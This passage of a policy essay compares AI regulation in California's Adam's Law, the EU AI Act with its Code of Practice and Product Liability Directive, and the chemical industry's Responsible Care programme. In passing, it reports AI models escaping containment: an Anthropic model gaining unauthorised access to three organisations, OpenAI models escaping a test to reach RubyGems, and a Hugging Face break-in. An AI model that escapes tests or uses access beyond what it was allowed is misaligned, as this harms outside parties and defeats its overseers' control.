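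Suppose, with invented figures, that a time limit on a romantic companion app prevents $4 million of harm and costs users $1 million in lost benefits. The same limit on a homework assistant prevents $0.5 million of harm and costs users $3 million. Applying the limit to both would produce a net benefit of $0.5 million. A duty of care that led only the companion app to adopt the limit would produce a net benefit of $3 million. But if the app's managers convinced themselves that no limit was necessary, and nobody sued, the benefit would be zero.

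It seems sensible to set fixed rules for conduct with little legitimate use, such as expressing romantic interest in a child, and to require companies to test for risks and mitigate them where the right precaution depends on the product. The time limits fit this division least well, because the same two-hour limit applies whether a teenager uses a chatbot for companionship or algebra. Parents can raise the limit, but a teenager without a linked parent account can't.

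### Free speech

The time limits and content rules may face constitutional challenges. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the state can regulate an AI system operating on its own because the system has no free-speech rights. The committee relied partly on the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein and on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection might weaken when an AI system rather than a person makes the expressive choice.

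Restrictions on AI could still violate the rights of human beings, as Sunstein also warned. Teenagers have some right to receive speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The committee wrote that the judge in the Garcia case had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, but she had only declined to accept it at that early stage.

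Some parts of Adam's Law are more open to free-speech challenges than others. A company could argue that a rule against excessive flattery lets the state choose which opinions a chatbot may express. That argument is harder to make against turning off push notifications, which does not depend on what the chatbot says. Required reminders that a chatbot is AI raise the issue of compelled speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, is challenging California's mental health labels for social media, arguing that companies should not have to act as the government's "mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. The AI reminders should be easier for the state to defend because they state a plain fact rather than a disputed claim about mental health.

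Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over AB 1709, the law on addictive social media (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). The case does not involve the chatbot law, but a ruling on whether a state can restrict engaging features for minors would influence any later challenge to it. If a court strikes down one part of Adam's Law, the parts that work without it can survive.

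### Conflicting state laws and federal override

Other states are writing their own chatbot rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a bill passed in New York that builds on the approach Newsom vetoed. A company could therefore have to take reasonable measures in California, meet a stricter standard in New York, and follow different age-check laws in Texas and Utah.

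Large companies can afford to follow several sets of state rules more easily than small ones. If each set cost $500,000 a year to follow, ten would cost $5 million. That would be a minor expense for OpenAI but nearly all the revenue Character.AI earned in its best month. The usual proposal is a single federal law. Its effect would depend largely on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed or a maximum that cancelled stricter rules such as California's time limits.

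Congress has considered both protecting users and overriding state laws. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would go further than Adam's Law, banning AI companions for minors and requiring age verification. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue under federal law and treat AI systems as products, settling one of the main disputes in the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and Senate talks on a broader AI safety bill had stalled by late September.

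Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would replace many of those laws but leave child-safety laws in place. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so California's chatbot rules remain enforceable unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

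## The European Union's code of practice and product liability rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states, while the US Congress has failed to pass a single AI law for the whole country. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to comply with part of the Act. From December 9, 2026, new product liability rules will let people injured by defective software, including AI, claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

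### A voluntary code attached to binding duties

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that regulators can't enforce them until 2027 for models that were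 already on the market.

These duties are broad. For example, a developer must "assess" a risk, but the Act does not specify which tests are good enough. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to supply such details, and the Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55.

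The code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so it is a voluntary guideline, but it offers an unusual legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. A signatory that ignores the code loses this advantage and may face a fine if it has broken the Act. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

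The EU's code of practice resembles Dean Ball's proposal to reward certified companies with protection from lawsuits, but the EU's reward is much smaller. Following the code makes it easier for a company to satisfy the regulator, but people the company injures can still sue.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which may not include the latest signatures, names 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

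xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must prove this through what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories.

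A company that stays out of the White House accord has promised nothing, but one that refuses to sign the EU code is still bound by the AI Act if it offers its models in Europe. Meta, which refused, then has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, which signed. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code and explain how they satisfy the Act. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Together, the code and the Act largely meet the condition that a guideline bind those who cause the harm, at least for companies that serve the European market.

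The code's coverage is weaker. Its safety chapter requires companies to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but the code was not written to address a single family's conversations with a chatbot. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before Grok altered photographs to make people appear undressed.

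### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with revenue above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the $1 million maximum per violation under SB 53. For companies with revenue above roughly $1.2 billion, the maximum also exceeds the $35 million fine needed in the earlier example of a $10 million precaution.

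That example assumed that the regulator catches one offender in five, which may be optimistic. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. Those staff have to assess models from companies that each employ thousands.

### The first investigations

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about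 copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to answer.

The break-in at Hugging Face made questions about security more urgent. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

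*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only within limits that OpenAI had agreed to, but the AI Office has legal powers, so a company can't lawfully limit its questions in the same way.

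No fine had followed by early December. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

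### Models still in testing

The companies could make a serious argument that the AI Act does not cover models they are still testing. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think it therefore does not cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation centred on when a company places something on the market, and that it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

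The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This reading fits the Act's purpose, since a developer can't reduce the risk of losing control of a model during development if it waits until release to start. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was not meant for release, which makes it a very difficult first case for the Commission.

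One alleged breach looks easier to prove. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the EU has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit an incident report the Act required. If the Act applies during testing, the Commission can prove that breach by showing that no report arrived, without having to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

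The Commission's strongest powers may not help much in these cases. Recalling a model does nothing if nobody outside the company uses it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the model and was using a different one. He suggests restricting models' access to the internet until the company has dealt with the safety problem. OpenAI adopted a similar restriction for its most advanced training runs after its September pause, so a Commission order could make an existing safeguard harder to drop.

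### What the EU postponed

The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) lists the new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
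| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The same law added the ban on tools that digitally undress people without their consent, so it strengthened the Act as well as weakening it. The developers of the most powerful models gained little from the delays.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

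The AI Act penalises companies but does not compensate the people they injure. Injured people can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and services that people use over the internet. A developer in the EU therefore can't argue, as OpenAI has in California, that a chatbot is a service outside product liability law. If the developer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

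A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people, including children, will foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn new behaviour after release. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude or cap what they owe an injured person.

Only certain kinds of harm count:

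- death and physical injury;
- medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless people use it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

The psychological category matters most for companion chatbots. A teenager with diagnosed depression could claim compensation if a defective chatbot caused the depression, but ordinary sadness or embarrassment would not be enough. The preamble refers to harm that doctors have certified, that affects a person's general health and that could require treatment.

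Under the product liability directive, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves for a claim. A woman whose photo Grok sexualised would therefore have to show a recognised psychological injury to claim. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face recover its costs.

### Evidence and presumptions

Injured people often can't see how a product works, so the directive requires courts to order companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential, and can also require a company to compile information or present technical material in a form that people can understand.

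The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But the court presumes some of this in the situations below, unless the company proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company does not disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
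| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these could be very useful in AI cases. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even how its workings make the causal link hard to prove. The claimant still needs some evidence that the product was a likely cause. A family relying only on statistics, as in the earlier companion app example, would probably lose.

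The presumption for breaking a safety rule connects the directive to the AI Act. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so a company that ignores it has not broken a mandatory rule. If the company has also breached the Act, a claimant may be able to use the presumption, but courts will have to decide which of the Act's duties count as product safety rules. Because of the postponement, claimants can't point to a breach of most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

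Companies keep several defences. They owe nothing if they prove they never placed the product on the market, which would probably protect a developer whose research model escaped from a test. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A company is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless its own software update caused it.

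### Which products and which countries

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An older chatbot stays under the 1985 rules until its maker substantially modifies it. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance or purpose and increases the danger, but generally only if the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee the change. A company might therefore argue that its riskier new version is still the old product because it planned the change from the beginning. Courts will probably have to address this argument early.

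A directive also needs national laws to take effect, and member states had until December 9 to pass them. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts must still interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay. Whether a claimant can use the new rules this month depends on the country.

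Member states have been slow to implement the AI Act. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission who their national contact point was, although the deadline was August 2025.

### A claim over medical advice

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can add a common painkiller. The chatbot says the combination is safe, although doctors have long known it is not. She takes both for a week, suffers internal bleeding, and loses €20,000 in wages and medical costs.

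Under **fault-based rules**, which vary by country, she generally has to prove three things.

1. *The company was careless.* She might argue that it should have tested the chatbot on dangerous drug combinations. The test records are inside the company, and courts in many European countries give claimants only limited access to such documents.
2. *The carelessness caused the wrong answer.* Suppose proper testing would have removed 40% of such errors. The answer would then probably have been wrong anyway, so she could lose even though the company was careless.
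3. *The answer caused her injury.* Her conversation log shows what she read, and her medical records can show why she bled.

Under **the directive**, she has to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

1. *The chatbot is a product.* This is clear, but the company can argue that the answer itself was information, which the directive does not cover. In 2021, the EU's highest court rejected a claim by an Austrian reader who had followed a newspaper's health tip. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The woman can answer that a journalist wrote that column, while here the software produced the advice by running. She seems to have the better argument, but no court has tested it under the new directive.
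2. *The chatbot was defective.* She does not have to prove that the company was careless. The company may say that nobody expects a chatbot to be right every time, so its error rate will matter. If the court orders the company to disclose its tests and they show that the chatbot got this question wrong one time in 20, she has a strong case. If it failed one time in 100,000, her case is much weaker. If the company refuses to disclose the tests, the court presumes a defect.
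3. *The defect caused her injury.* Bleeding is what typically happens when someone takes this combination, so the court would probably presume the link. She does not need to show that better testing would have prevented the error.

The company could still ask the court to reduce the award if, for instance, she had ignored her pharmacist's warning.

With invented probabilities, suppose that under fault-based rules she has a 50% chance of proving carelessness, a 40% chance of proving that it caused the answer, and a 90% chance of proving the rest. Her chance of winning is

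0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%,

so the claim is worth €3,600 on average. If she has a 60% chance of proving a defect under the directive and a 90% chance of proving the rest, her chance of winning is 54% and the claim is worth €10,800. If a lawsuit costs her €6,000 whatever the result, she will sue only under the directive.

The difference could also change what companies do. If every victim sued, a 54% chance of winning would lead the company in the earlier example to take its $10 million precaution, but an 18% chance would not.

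### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people with fault-based claims. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that this fault caused the system's output. That would have helped the woman prove the second thing that fault-based rules require.

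In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to simplify EU rules for business. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the decision.

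The withdrawal matters most for harms and defendants that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that wrongly refuses a small business owner a loan. The loss is financial and the bank did not make the software, so the owner has to rely on national fault-based law, probably without knowing how the system reached its decision. The NTIA identified much the same problem in the United States.

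Other laws fill part of the gap. European data protection law lets people claim compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, and in many discrimination cases, the defendant has to disprove discrimination once a claimant has shown facts that suggest it. But these laws don't help someone with an ordinary financial loss. A company that operates in several countries also has to follow several sets of rules.

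### Costs, standards and delays

Small companies can least afford lawyers, documentation and insurance, and the EU has made some allowances for them. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the liability directive exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business. A larger customer can also agree not to recover compensation from a small software company whose component causes harm.

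Despite these allowances, an injured person can still sue a small company for the full loss. That is hard on the company, but a cap on damages would leave the injured person to bear the rest. Insurance would spread the cost more fairly if insurers can price the risk, but there is no evidence yet on how they will respond to the new rules. The directive requires the Commission to report on costs, benefits and the availability of insurance by December 2030.

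The complaint about slow standards is better supported. The Code of Practice was due in May 2025, but the Commission didn't publish it until July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. The high-risk rules also needed detailed technical standards, which were so late that the EU postponed the rules by a year or more. Companies can reasonably object to having to comply with a law before anyone has explained how.

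The code also suggests that a voluntary text can help make a binding law workable sooner. The experts finished it within a year, much faster than Europe's formal standards bodies have worked on the high-risk rules, and companies that disliked it could choose another way to comply. But companies may use delays in the details as a reason to postpone the duties themselves.

Strict rules may also make companies release products later in Europe, though the best-known delays involve other laws. Questions from the Irish privacy regulator delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot until July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features in the EU and blamed the bloc's competition rules for large platforms.

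Those cases show that companies will delay a launch over European law, but they don't show that the AI Act or the liability directive has the same effect. A delay also has benefits if the company uses it to fix a problem. Europeans lost some useful help while they waited four months for Bard, but they would have lost very little by waiting two more weeks for an image tool that can't digitally undress strangers.

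## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main US chemical trade association adopted a safety code called Responsible Care in 1989. Researchers have compared companies that took part with otherwise similar companies that did not, which nobody has done for voluntary AI guidelines. Fewer than one in ten American chemical companies took part, and federal law required members and non-members alike to report their toxic emissions. The results are poor for pollution and better, though less certain, for accidents.

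### Why the industry wrote a code

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A year later, the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia also leaked. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

No company could repair the industry's reputation alone. Surveys by Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the whole industry. Von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards, adds that companies hoped to prevent stricter laws. The association also tested its publicity on focus groups before launching the campaign.

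According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members had to follow ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergencies, transport and the safe use of products. They specified what companies had to organise without setting the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

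Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company checked it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but never had.

Even the duty to be open was weak in practice. In 1992, a campaign group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 facilities answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

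### Members' emissions

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. They measured a company's improvement as the yearly change in its facilities' average score.

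Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation between companies and years, but too large to be easily explained by chance. In a separate test comparing the periods before and after 1990, non-members' annual reductions in emissions increased by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Without the non-members, the programme could easily have taken credit for that.

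### The selection problem

Companies chose whether to join, and those that did were already larger and better known than those that didn't. They also polluted more than was typical for their line of business. Any difference in later results may therefore come from the kind of company that joins rather than from the code.

Imagine that old plants can cut emissions by 2% a year and new plants by 6%, whether or not they follow a code. If 80% of members' plants are old and only 20% of non-members' are, members will average 2.8% a year and non-members 5.2%. The code will seem to have slowed its members down, though it did nothing. The error can also go the other way. If companies that had already ordered cleaner equipment join for the publicity, the code gets credit for reductions that were coming anyway. (The early signatories of the 2023 White House pledge, whose practices probably fitted it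 already, raise the same suspicion.)

King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox also warn that members may have reported their emissions more accurately. Their data provide no evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

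Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To correct for selection, they looked for factors that would encourage a company to join without affecting the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. Membership then covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no local pressure. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer estimate of membership's effect. For companies with a single plant, they used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

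Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress.

The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey does not directly affect Louisiana. If Dow copied cleaner equipment from one plant to the other, the programme would look better than it was, so copying can't explain a bad result. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the programme would look worse than it was.

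The figure also depends a good deal on the sample and method. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same researchers used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. Members looked about 20% worse than comparable non-members before the researchers corrected for selection. Correcting for it shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. It seems safer to conclude that the code reduced pollution little, if at all, than that it raised pollution by any particular amount.

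One comparison in the draft is much more favourable to the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at other plants. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster whether or not they are members.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety code could make pollution worse because membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, so the bad ones came under less pressure. There is some evidence of reduced scrutiny in workplace safety. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones, though not fewer inspections overall. Barnett and King point to several self-regulatory bodies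 that benefited companies in their industries, although researchers had found no evidence that these bodies limited members' harmful practices.

### Fewer accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) reached a more favourable result. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

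This time they used an air pollution law to correct for selection. The law forced some companies to reduce certain pollutants, which made the programme's pollution code cheaper for them to accept. It should not have affected accidents directly, since a chimney filter, for example, does not prevent falls. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the rates behind their main estimate.

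| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

The difference between the last two rows is 2.99 accidents, a reduction of 69%. There are reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. It is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. It also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants.

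A second method, which matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Compared with the members' actual rate, that is a fall of roughly 30%, which is easier to believe and still valuable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year in property damage. But their calculation used every plant that had ever belonged to a member, and only about 570 did in an average year, so the true figure is probably closer to $100 million.

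The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and did not find that membership significantly reduced accidents. They suggest that either the programme helped mainly at the start or the rest of the industry caught up.

### Harms that a company bears itself

A company is more likely to act when it bears a larger share of the harm, as in the arithmetic of precautions at the start. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. The average accident in the savings estimate caused $26 million in property damage alone. Toxic emissions mostly affect people outside the company, and companies could legally release several of the chemicals in the federal database without limit.

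Improving safety also cost less than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety depends largely on managers' attention, and the programme was quite good at securing that attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, plants had to audit themselves, and executives from leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers also had strong reason to cooperate. To cut pollution, companies usually had to redesign a process or buy treatment equipment, which took money as well as attention.

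The studies cannot separate these explanations, because accidents were both more costly to the company and cheaper to prevent. Either way, the code seems to have worked as a reminder to do things that were already in the company's interest. That is still useful, because companies often overlook cheap precautions, and preventing an injury benefits the worker even if the company did it because of insurance costs.

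### What outside certification changed

The association agreed in 2002 to require outside certification. By then, laws covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so a programme meant to go beyond the law no longer went much beyond it. The figures come from a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). When the Duke Chronicle reported the unfavourable research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

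Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had to complete the first round of audits by the end of 2007. A company that failed to do so could now lose its membership.

Two studies compared how members' and non-members' results changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

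This is not very surprising, though it is disappointing for anyone who hopes that external audits will make a weak code effective. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, and a plant could have an excellent system and still have high emissions. Companies also chose their own auditors. And about 60% of members had already taken part in a voluntary peer review that began in 1996, which left less for certification to improve.

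Evidence from another programme is more encouraging. The 2013 draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified facilities reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. But the certified facilities had volunteered, so the selection problem applies here too.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The chemical studies were possible only because the law required companies to publish their emissions. King and Lenox say that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible". This is mostly true of AI, which has no public register of how often each company's chatbot mishandles a suicidal user or its agents break into someone's computer. The researchers who scored the 2023 White House pledges had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

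Even with a register, there would be too few AI companies to compare signatories with non-signatories. King and Lenox could compare 130 Responsible Care members with well over a thousand non-members, but six companies signed the 2026 accord and almost no comparable company stayed out. Researchers would have to compare products, countries or groups of users instead.

The pace also differs, since the chemical industry took about 16 years to move from its first code to mandatory certification, while AI companies replace their models within months. Von Knebel thinks Responsible Care's ability to change could justify starting with fairly weak AI standards and tightening them later. That seems too optimistic, because Responsible Care's tightening came late and had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, and von Knebel also warns that weak standards can create a false sense of security.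 Speed does have one advantage, because an AI company can change a safeguard for every user overnight and see within weeks whether the failures become rarer, whereas a chemical company may need a new production line to reduce its emissions.

The distinction between accidents and pollution is probably the part of this history that applies best to AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that AI companies will spend too little on preventing harms to third parties. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants hurts the accused, not the court that bought it. The sexualised images that Grok made of strangers are similar. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is more like a factory explosion, because its maker may lose the customer, and a voluntary code could help there by getting managers to pay attention. Companion chatbots fall in between. A teenager's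 death can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but the attachment that puts some users at risk also keeps them coming back.

Some writers on AI prefer a different model, the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the result unusually effective and says AI companies have a similar motive, since one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. Chemical companies had that motive too, but no regulator backed their code. The nuclear institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which shut down a plant in one case and can also revoke an operator's licence.

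Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, but they compete much harder than government-regulated electricity utilities. Andrew King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation, and also need impartial checks on compliance. The White House accord provides for some checking but gives no regulator the job of punishing a company that fails to comply. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is closer to the nuclear arrangement.
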